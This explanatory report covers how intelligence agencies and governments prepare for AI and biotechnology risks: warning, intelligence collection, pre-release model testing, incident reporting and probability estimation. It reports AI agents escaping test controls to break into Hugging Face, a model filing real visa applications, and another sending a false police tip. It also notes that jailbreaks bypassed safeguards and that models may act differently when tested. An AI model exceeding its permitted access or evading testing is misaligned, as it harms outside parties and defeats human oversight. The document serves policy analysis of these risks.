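# How intelligence agencies and governments prepare for risks from AI and biotechnology

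## The risks in question and the people who must prepare for them

Engineered pandemics and disasters caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are low-probability, high-impact risks. They are unlikely in any given year, but would do so much damage that planners still have to consider them. Intelligence agencies watch for them, and health departments, regulators and emergency services would have to prevent or cope with them. These events are too rare for any of these bodies to learn from repeated experience, as fire brigades do.

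On 28 February 2023, Jason Matheny warned the US House committee that oversees the intelligence agencies about AI and synthetic biology, which is the design and building of living things or their parts. Matheny is the president of RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and once directed the agency that develops advanced technology for American intelligence. He appeared alongside the leaders of other research organisations, in a session RAND described in *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2023). In the *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, he briefly covered Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, then told members that both technologies posed "grave security challenges for which we are currently unprepared".

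### What could go wrong

The worst case in biology is a man-made pandemic. Matheny warned that new tools could let a state, a group or a single person build, perhaps unintentionally, novel viruses able to kill many millions of people. Preventing an accident calls for laboratory safety, while preventing an attack means controlling who gets the materials and know-how.

Matheny's examples of AI risks were new cyber weapons and disinformation on an unprecedented scale, both of which involve people using AI to do harm. His short statement left out the risk that an AI system does something nobody told it to do. By 2026 heads of agencies were talking about that risk openly. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised it in his annual speech on threats in October. As LBC reported in *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he spoke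 of the "alignment problem", the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, and remarked that humans have no experience of facing an actor smarter than they are. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote more briefly in its *Annual Threat Assessment*, the public survey of dangers that it owes Congress each year, that humans must keep control of the machines and of how people use them.

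Of the ways people might misuse AI, McCallum gave the most weight to biological weapons, though he stressed that this had not yet happened. He worried that AI might give unskilled people the knowledge they need to obtain such weapons, which many terrorists of the past 25 years wanted but found hard to get. He also worried that AI might generate pathogens nobody has seen before. The first risk would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while the second would increase the damage a capable few could do, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

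The tools are dual use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so banning them is unattractive. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists among their benefits faster drug discovery, better design of messenger RNA (the molecule in several covid vaccines) and medicine tailored to individual patients. The same tools can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts needed to make a biological weapon. A government therefore learns little from knowing that a laboratory owns them.

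### Where capabilities stood in 2026

In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research institute in California, announced that AI had helped to compose complete working genomes. According to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times, the researchers used models that learn from DNA sequences roughly as chatbots learn from text, and 16 of the designs became live bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, which killed *E. coli*. Bacteriophages do not infect people and have medical uses, but the work showed that AI can help to design a whole viral genome that functions.

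The evidence on misuse is harder to interpret. On 10 September the AI company Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot, Claude, for research that could have supported biological weapons development. The company blocked the users, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Because dual-use research also has legitimate purposes, these cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon. Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrail would have stopped the users if it had not.

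In July, AI systems acting outside their instructions caused a real security breach. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on systems meant to have no internet access. The agents got round the controls and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July and disclosed its role two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Anthropic has since reported three incidents in which its own models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by an employee of a security firm, attributes some of the year's incidents to configuration errors that left internet access open while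 the models' instructions described a simulation.

Some evidence, mostly about beginners, points the other way. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran a laboratory study of whether language models help novices with practical biology. The research group SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, as Homeland Security Newswire noted in *Our Picks*. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It found them getting better at biology questions but still struggling to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, as EconoTimes reported in *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

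These findings are compatible with the bacteriophage result, because experts with specialised models and a well-equipped laboratory can do things that a beginner with a chatbot cannot. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) expect this gap to narrow. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, they argue that AI help with biological knowledge and design, cheaper DNA synthesis and sequencing, and laboratory automation are giving new actors capabilities once confined to state programmes. Tests of AI models cover only part of this change, since the price of DNA can fall whether or not chatbots improve.

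### Who does what

Officials distinguish two kinds of warning. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of threat is growing, given early enough to change policy but without a date or place. McCallum's speech was an example. Tactical warning is notice of a specific event, such as who plans to release which pathogen, where and when, and police can act on it immediately. Officials may never get tactical warning of an engineered pandemic, because preparing one could look much like ordinary research. They would then have to prepare on the basis of strategic warning alone, even though busy people find it easy to put off acting on it.

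Mostly, one group of people produces warnings and another acts on them. Collectors gather raw material such as intercepted messages, reports from human sources, satellite pictures and scientific papers. Analysts work out what it means and how sure they can be. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, prepared the 2026 threat assessment with the rest of the Intelligence Community. The assessment's foreword describes their job as giving early warning "to inform national policymakers". Policy makers (ministers, legislators and the officials who advise them) then decide what to do and what to spend.

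By convention, intelligence analysts do not recommend policies. An analyst who favours a policy may slant the facts towards it, and a leader who has already chosen one may pressure the analyst to support it. Either can lead to politicisation, the bending of intelligence judgements to suit what leaders want to hear or do. But the convention also means that an analyst can give a correct warning in time and still have no say over whether anybody acts on it.

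Emergency managers plan and run the response to a disaster, including hospital beds, supplies and messages to the public. Regulators write and enforce the rules that private parties must follow. For example, the US government has imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA, which a would-be attacker may have to get from a supplier.

The companies that build the technology fit this scheme badly. They decide what to release and to whom, and only they can routinely see how customers use it. In the five cases of September 2026, Anthropic in effect collected the information, analysed it and enforced the result. In July, OpenAI was the source of the trouble and also best placed to observe it. Governments also depend on these firms for resources to study them. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promised up to £300 million of backing for a new British laboratory. The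 Hindustan Times put the government's share at £100 million, with up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. That may well be a sensible bargain, but a body set up partly to stop AI from helping weapon makers will draw much of its support from companies that make the AI.

### What a 1% chance adds up to

The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 assessment mainly covers the year ahead. A one-year view is reasonable for drug smuggling or missile tests but poorly suited to rare catastrophes. The contents page has headings for AI and quantum computing but not for biotechnology, although the text warns that biological warfare capabilities continue to grow.

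Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. (The figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured it.) The chance of getting through one year unharmed is 0.99. If the years are independent, so that what happens in one has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through thirty of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, which comes to about 0.74. That leaves a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe in thirty years, about one in four. In general, for a yearly chance *p* and a span of *n* years:

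chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 1% chance each year comes to about 26% over thirty years and about 63% over a century. A yearly chance of 0.1%, which most people would treat as zero, still comes to about 3% over thirty years. A risk of one in four over thirty years is the kind people insure their houses against, and here the loss might be millions of lives.

The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which may not be true of a fast-moving technology. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year, the thirty-year figure exceeds one half. Uncertainty about the true rate lowers the figure instead. If the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or zero, the average for the first year is still 1%, but the thirty-year figure falls to about 23%, because each year without an event makes it a little more likely that the true rate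 is zero. Which correction matters more depends on how the risk arises.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would yield them. For example, the chance that an untrained person could make a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help depends on what has been stopping untrained people so far. A good chatbot removes the obstacle if they lacked written instructions, but it may not help much if they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. The SecureBio and RAND analysis suggests that mistakes by the AI models were also part of the obstacle in 2025, and a better model could avoid them. Three experts could therefore accept the same laboratory results and still give very different odds for 2030, and averaging those odds would not show which expert was right about the obstacle.

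### From observation to action

A hypothetical case shows how preparation is supposed to work. A foreign company releases a free AI model that gives unusually good advice on laboratory work with viruses. Someone in government has to notice the release, and analysts have to judge what it changes and how likely it is to lead to harm. Few analysts have worked in a virology laboratory, so they need help from outside specialists who have. If everyone quickly agrees that the model is harmless, or that it is a disaster, someone should test that view before it becomes settled. Budget officials then weigh the danger against other spending priorities. A minister has to take the warning seriously enough to give an order, and the order has to take effect before anyone is harmed. Emergency managers rehearse their response in case the order isn't enough. A permanent organization needs to be responsible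 for all of this work, so that a new group of people doesn't have to start again with the next release.

A failure at any stage of preparation can waste the work done before and after it. An excellent intelligence estimate is useless to a minister who never sees it, and officials may rehearse their response thoroughly but for the wrong disease. Three difficulties recur across these stages.

One difficulty in preparing for these risks is the lack of a track record. Insurers can price house fires from decades of claims, but there are no comparable records for engineered pandemics or runaway AI systems. Officials therefore have little practice in recognising such events or estimating their likelihood. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed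 technology contact thought superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK reported that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. This false alarm was perhaps harmless, but the same inexperience could as easily lead an official to mistake a real case for a routine technical fault.

Matheny told the committee that the expertise needed to assess these technologies is mostly in private firms and has rarely been involved in national security. This expertise may reach officials in unusual ways. In 2023 the scientist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande brought a sealed container of a dozen test tubes to a briefing for White House officials. According to RAND, the tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if properly assembled, and Casagrande's point was that a chatbot had given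 him the recipe. The demonstration made an impression, but governments would do better not to rely on such visits. Companies don't know everything about their own products either. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) observed in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that biosecurity guardrails are hard to build when nobody knows how some AI systems will act.

The last difficulty is that the burden of preparing comes before the benefit. Governments must pay for vaccine research and DNA screening now, and rules on dual-use work slow down honest biologists immediately, but the benefit is preventing a disaster that might otherwise happen at some unknown date. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, told the Hindustan Times that nobody knows how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance or who will try to exploit them first, only that the window for building preventive infrastructure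 is open now. This is awkward for politicians, because a minister who serves four years under a steady 1% yearly risk has about a 96% chance of leaving office before a disaster happens, whether or not she spent the money.

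## How governments learn what AI and biotechnology can do

Scientific and technical intelligence is the collection and analysis of information on what others can do with science and technology. American agencies developed many of its methods during the Cold War, when they mostly wanted to know how many missiles the Soviet Union had and how far those missiles could fly. The methods still work well for missiles, but much less well for laboratories and AI companies.

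### Missiles, laboratories and AI companies

A long-range missile is hard to hide. Its builders need factories and launch sites that satellites can photograph, and they have to test it on flights of thousands of kilometres that foreign radar can detect. During a test, the missile also radios data about its engines and guidance to the engineers. American listening posts picked up these signals, called telemetry, and analysts used them to estimate the missile's range and the weight it could carry.

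American analysts still made mistakes. In the late 1950s, they greatly overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would soon have, largely because they could not see into the country. In 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites showed very few launch sites, which soon settled the question because missile sites are easy to recognize from above.

A vaccine plant and a biological weapons plant can look the same from above, and they use much of the same equipment. An AI company is easier to observe in some ways, since a large data centre needs a lot of land and electricity, but the building gives only a rough idea of how capable its models are.

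| Target | What agencies can collect | What it tells them | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile programme | Satellite pictures, radar tracks, telemetry | Number, range and payload | Designs that nobody has tested yet |
| Biological laboratory | Papers, purchases, intercepted messages, human sources | Equipment, skills and open research topics | The purpose of the work |
| AI company | Chip sales, data-centre construction, papers, the public product | Computing power and what released models can do | Unreleased models, and new methods that need less computing power |

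### Four obstacles and six remedies

In his 2023 statement, Matheny gave four reasons why intelligence agencies struggle with synthetic biology and AI. Commercial firms often drive the work, and they frequently fall outside the agencies' collection priorities. The technologies advance faster than governments can change their policies or reorganise. Most of the expertise is in the private sector. Finally, the technologies lack a conventional "signature", an observable feature that separates benign from malicious use, or deliberate misuse from an accident.

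Some of these obstacles are much easier to remove than others. Leaders can change collection priorities with a memo and, with more effort, bring in private experts. But no reform will change the fact that a fermenter looks the same whether it contains anthrax or vaccine.

Matheny proposed six remedies. He wanted synthetic biology and AI to rank higher in the documents that tell American agencies what to collect. He asked for a strategy to collect much more on the main companies and institutes in authoritarian states, perhaps starting with a survey of what government departments and allies need to know and can't find out. To carry out the strategy, agencies would sign information-sharing agreements with universities and firms, and identify hundreds of leading scientists and engineers who could get security clearances and advise them.

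The other three proposals cover how American agencies would use the information. The agencies would write National Intelligence Estimates, their formal joint judgements, on worldwide trends in both fields, including supply chains and talent as well as weapons. They would share classified findings with technologically advanced allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would also publicise authoritarian governments' breaches of treaties and norms, using a procedure to decide which secrets are worth revealing to do so.

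Most of this addresses priorities and expertise. Very little addresses speed, since clearances and formal estimates both take time, and the signature is still missing. The collection strategy also focuses on authoritarian states, which is natural in a statement about foreign intelligence but leaves out private groups in friendly countries and American companies.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made some medicines and vaccines while secretly developing weapons for the military.

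In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence doubted this, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the government consulted, found it plausible, and the dispute continued for more than a decade. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he wrote with colleagues, showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

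Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described a programme that had employed tens of thousands of people.

The Soviet Union interested American intelligence more than any other country, so low priority does not explain this failure. Outside expertise did not prevent it either, as Meselson's first judgement shows. The agencies lacked a signature to detect, and in the end they relied on a person who had worked inside the weapons programme. A later workshop at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, produced a related idea. Its report, *Strategic latency and warning*, records business experts' view that people may matter more than deep technical knowledge for recognising a technology's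 potential. The experts were thinking of promising inventions rather than hidden weapons, but knowing who is working with whom helps in both cases.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed 13 people. It had tried biological weapons first. From 1990 its members made what they hoped was botulinum toxin and sprayed it from vehicles, apparently without making anybody ill. In the summer of 1993 they sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building in Tokyo's Kameido district. Neighbours complained about the smell and local officials took samples, but nobody identified the bacteria until years later. Genetic tests then showed that the sect had used a strain that vets give to animals as a vaccine, which is practically harmless to people.

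A US Senate investigation found later in 1995 that American agencies had paid Aum almost no attention before the subway attack, although the sect had an office in New York and thousands of followers in Russia. The Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. Matheny's remedies would not have fixed this failure of priorities, because Aum was neither a company nor an institute in an authoritarian state, and Japan could not have shared with its allies what its police had not found out.

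Residents smelled the attack, and officials had a sample from it in storage. But the officials had no reason to suspect anthrax, and no routine for sending the sample to someone who did.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that it said matched or beat a leading OpenAI model on several tests. It also claimed to have developed its models far more cheaply than its American rivals. Share prices fell sharply, especially for the chip maker Nvidia. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. Some Pentagon staff, however, had reportedly used the company's chatbot the previous autumn.

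The Cipher Brief argues that anyone who knew where to look could have found signs of DeepSeek's rise. Chinese media had profiled the company in 2023, describing its ambitions and its large office. Hangzhou, where it is based, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times.

Many Chinese start-ups had flattering profiles, new offices and local subsidies, so an analyst who raised the alarm about each of them would have been wrong nearly every time. DeepSeek's technical papers were better evidence. The paper for V3, the model before R1, came out in December 2024, about a month before the markets reacted. It put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million, excluding earlier research. The agencies' knowledge at the time is still largely secret, and they may have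 written a warning that nobody read. On the public evidence, though, the problem was a shortage of people who could see what the papers implied.

That supports the proposals on private expertise that Matheny made two years earlier. The Cipher Brief attributes the slow progress partly to burdensome reviews, which intelligence experts have to clear before talking to their counterparts in American industry because their agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection.

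DeepSeek also let anyone download its models, so foreign governments could test them directly, which no missile programme had ever allowed. In September 2025, eight months after the surprise, the US government's AI testing centre published results from its own experiments. It found that the models trailed the best American ones and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions.

### Can a machine teach laboratory skill?

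Aum Shinrikyo had money, years to work and some scientifically trained members, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. Scholars disagree about how much a lack of tacit knowledge explains such failures, and the answer affects what agencies should watch.

In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had built live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA. Many commentators concluded that anybody could now do the same. Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, examines the experiment in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She interviewed the people involved and found that one step, preparing an extract of human cells in which the virus could form, depended on skill that the published method didn't convey. She argues that American intelligence tends to count materials and published know-how but overlook the working practices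 that make them useful, and she finds the same habit in the mistaken claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on organisation in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws partly on interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists. When the Soviet Union set up anthrax production at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the new plant received written procedures and experienced staff from an older one, but still took years to make the procedures work. Secrecy made things worse, because scientists who are not allowed to talk to each other cannot easily pass on what they have learned. She attributes Aum's failure partly to how the sect was run.

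In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to developing biological weapons. They think much of the knowledge people call tacit can be put into words, and that AI models can already do this.

Which side is right depends on what kind of skill a beginner lacks. Some of it is knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what a dying cell culture looks like and what usually causes it. A chatbot that can examine a photograph and suggest the cause may well supply that knowledge, but it can't supply manual dexterity. AI could also change the organisational problem. It won't make the members of a sect trust each other, but if it let two people do the work of ten, a group would have fewer members to train and fewer secrets to keep.

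Active Site's study of novices is the most direct test so far. In a trial held between June and August 2025, Active Site randomly assigned 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants then attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The results were published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

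Only 5.2% of participants with language models (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without (about five). The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

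Because so few people finished in either group, a trial of this size could detect only a very large effect, and these numbers don't show that AI was useless. The researchers' best estimate was that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made people somewhat less successful, or more than twice as successful. The trial is evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It provides little evidence about 2026 models, and none about people who already have some training.

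If skill and organisation are still the main barrier to making biological weapons, agencies should focus most on who has worked with dangerous microbes, who is hiring them and which groups have stayed together long enough to learn. If AI is lowering that barrier, these signs will become less reliable, and what AI models can do will matter more.

### Testing models before release

Governments can learn what an AI model can do by testing it before its public release. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which has changed its name more than once. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work.

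A company gives the testers access to a model before release. They ask it questions in fields such as biology and compare its answers with those of human experts. They also give it practical computer tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and try to get past the safeguards meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude this way. The American team found that publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases.

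Government staff can test an AI model themselves, so an intelligence service doesn't have to infer its capabilities from purchases or buildings, as it usually would. Testing also eases two of Matheny's obstacles, because the company supplies the model and the government learns about it before adversaries can use it.

American companies take part voluntarily. An executive order of June 2026 created a framework for cooperation and shortened a period in it from 90 days to 30. Insurance Journal (2026) quoted the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, as calling the change "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. The shorter period also leaves less time for work, and laboratory experiments with human participants can easily take longer than a month. The administration moved faster because Anthropic chose to announce that its new model,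 Mythos, was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. This announcement was the government's most important warning of the spring.

Tests also have technical limits. They show what a model did for particular testers with particular instructions, so another user with better tools or more patience may get more out of it. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. And a test before release comes too late to catch problems that occur while the company is training the model or using it internally.

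On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published proposals for a law that would apply earlier in a model's development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and that independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. Testing would be mandatory, and the government could block unsafe models. The embedded evaluators may be the most useful part for keeping governments informed, because they could see what a model does on an ordinary working day.

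### Who learned what, and when

The incidents of 2026 show how much governments currently depend on companies for information. When Hugging Face was broken into in July, it disclosed the break-in publicly before OpenAI had noticed anything unusual.

In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had sent visa applications to the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and used that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, but the public learned of the first applications about five months after the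 model sent them.

Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer writes that the company detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months.

Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. A duty to report quickly would have saved days, while better monitoring of the model could have saved two months. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, reported that AI companies often disclosed such episodes weeks or months after they occurred, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. When outsiders find an incident first, they cannot easily tell whether the company failed to look for it or kept quiet about it.

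No public evidence suggests that a government agency was the first to notice any of these three incidents, even though two of them involved messages sent to public authorities. The officials in Kameido had no reason to suspect anthrax, and a clerk who receives an incomplete visa form similarly has no reason to suspect that an AI was involved.

### A reporting system in the making

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gives it until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for building a system through which AI developers would alert the government early to breaches, hacks and similar problems. In October the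 task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification. It discussed no new laws or rules at its meeting that month.

A day later NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident", a definition any reporting system will need, as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricked the agent into the action. The visa applications probably count, even though nobody hacked anything. The guidance also defines near-misses as events that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one, and it offers companies channels for reporting both.

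Near-misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than disasters and can show which safeguards fail repeatedly before a failure does serious harm. But a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so ranking companies by number of reports would make the careful company look dangerous.

Candour also carries a legal risk. Hoefer points out that a good report, which sets out what failed, who knew and when, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. The administration has tried both threats and incentives. In an interview with The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, Michael said that the government could use export controls against companies that refuse to work with it. On 12 November the task force urged agencies to be more lenient on liability.

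Press accounts disagree about who would benefit from a US proposal to limit liability for cyber incidents. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, in *US recommendation to AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents*, relayed a Bloomberg report of a recommendation that agencies limit liability for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, described relief for companies that suffer attacks when AI overwhelms their defences. The French site LeMagIT, in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), understood it as relief for AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

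Protecting victims would encourage a hospital or a bank to admit that it had been attacked, and would leave the AI developer under pressure. Protecting developers might produce franker reports, but it would also remove one of their reasons to prevent incidents. American aviation has long had a compromise. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Tying relief for AI companies to prompt reporting in the same way would give them a reason to look for incidents sooner. Companies could still face private lawsuits even if agencies waived penalties.

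By early December the reporting system was still unfinished. CNA reported that Michael had described progress on national standards at the November meeting. The task force met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors and introducing internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* listed no milestones concerning incident reports.

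California may act sooner. Its 2025 law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, already requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them. Only grave events count as critical safety incidents, so an unwanted visa application might not qualify. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations to expand the reporting requirement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

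### The law that protects sharing

The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is close to expiring. It protects companies from some legal liability when they voluntarily share information about digital threats with each other and with the government. It also covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. If the law lapses, companies may still share much of what they know, but their lawyers will have more reason to advise against it.

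The timing is poor because the government is asking for more of this information. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share weaknesses found by advanced AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for the same kind of information.

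Congress originally set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It has lapsed twice since then, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A temporary spending bill most recently extended it in September 2026, to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

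The House of Representatives has passed an annual defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on its own defence bill failed in July because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's total cost. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, also insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October. On 23 November, the December deadline was 18 days away and had not changed.

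## Estimating the chance of events that have never happened

Analysts have to judge both what a technology can do and how likely it is to cause a disaster. They then have to state their judgement of the likelihood in a form that readers understand. American intelligence agencies have argued about how to word such judgements since the early Cold War.

### Words for odds

Sherman Kent ran the CIA office that drafted the agencies' joint estimates for much of the 1950s and 1960s. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled a March 1951 estimate in which the agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other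 members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

No attack came. That doesn't show who was right, because an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied phrases to numbers. "Probable" meant about 75%, for instance, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%. They wanted to reserve "possible," without a modifier, for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, to signal that readers should make contingency plans. An engineered pandemic seems to fit that use. But Kent saw that readers stop noticing the word when analysts use it for trivial things. A budget official also can't rank two dangers that are described only as possible.

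The agencies did not adopt Kent's table. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought it gave language a false precision. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a history published by the CIA.

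American analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. Analysts who state a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
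| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale works for questions such as whether a government will fall this year, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose one group of analysts puts the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 and another at 1 in 10,000. One in 30 is about 3%, so the first group writes "remote". One in 10,000 is 0.01%, which is below the bottom of the scale, but the second group has no better word and will probably write "remote" as well. A minister would then read the same word in both reports. If the yearly chances stay constant, however, the first estimate implies a 64% chance of an engineered pandemic within thirty years, and the second implies a 0.3% chance.

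ODNI could add bands below 1%, but they would help only if analysts had some way to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. Kent started with eleven grades of likelihood and cut them to five because his evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Analysts may also rarely use the directive's scale. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments estimates that only a tiny percentage of them used it.

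### Where a number can come from

Some philosophers and economists have doubted that anyone can give a probability for a one-off event. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) traces this doubt to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. The paper also gives the usual reply, that every event is unique in some respect, so a forecaster always has to choose which past cases to compare it with.

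Counting those past cases gives a base rate. In a 2022 tournament, teams of forecasters worked out how often a natural disease had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that their most common estimate was 0.3% to 0.35% a year, from which several teams calculated a 20% to 24% chance of such an outbreak by 2100. Other estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on which period and epidemics a team included. Most forecasters then predicted a risk below the historical rate, mainly because of modern medicine.

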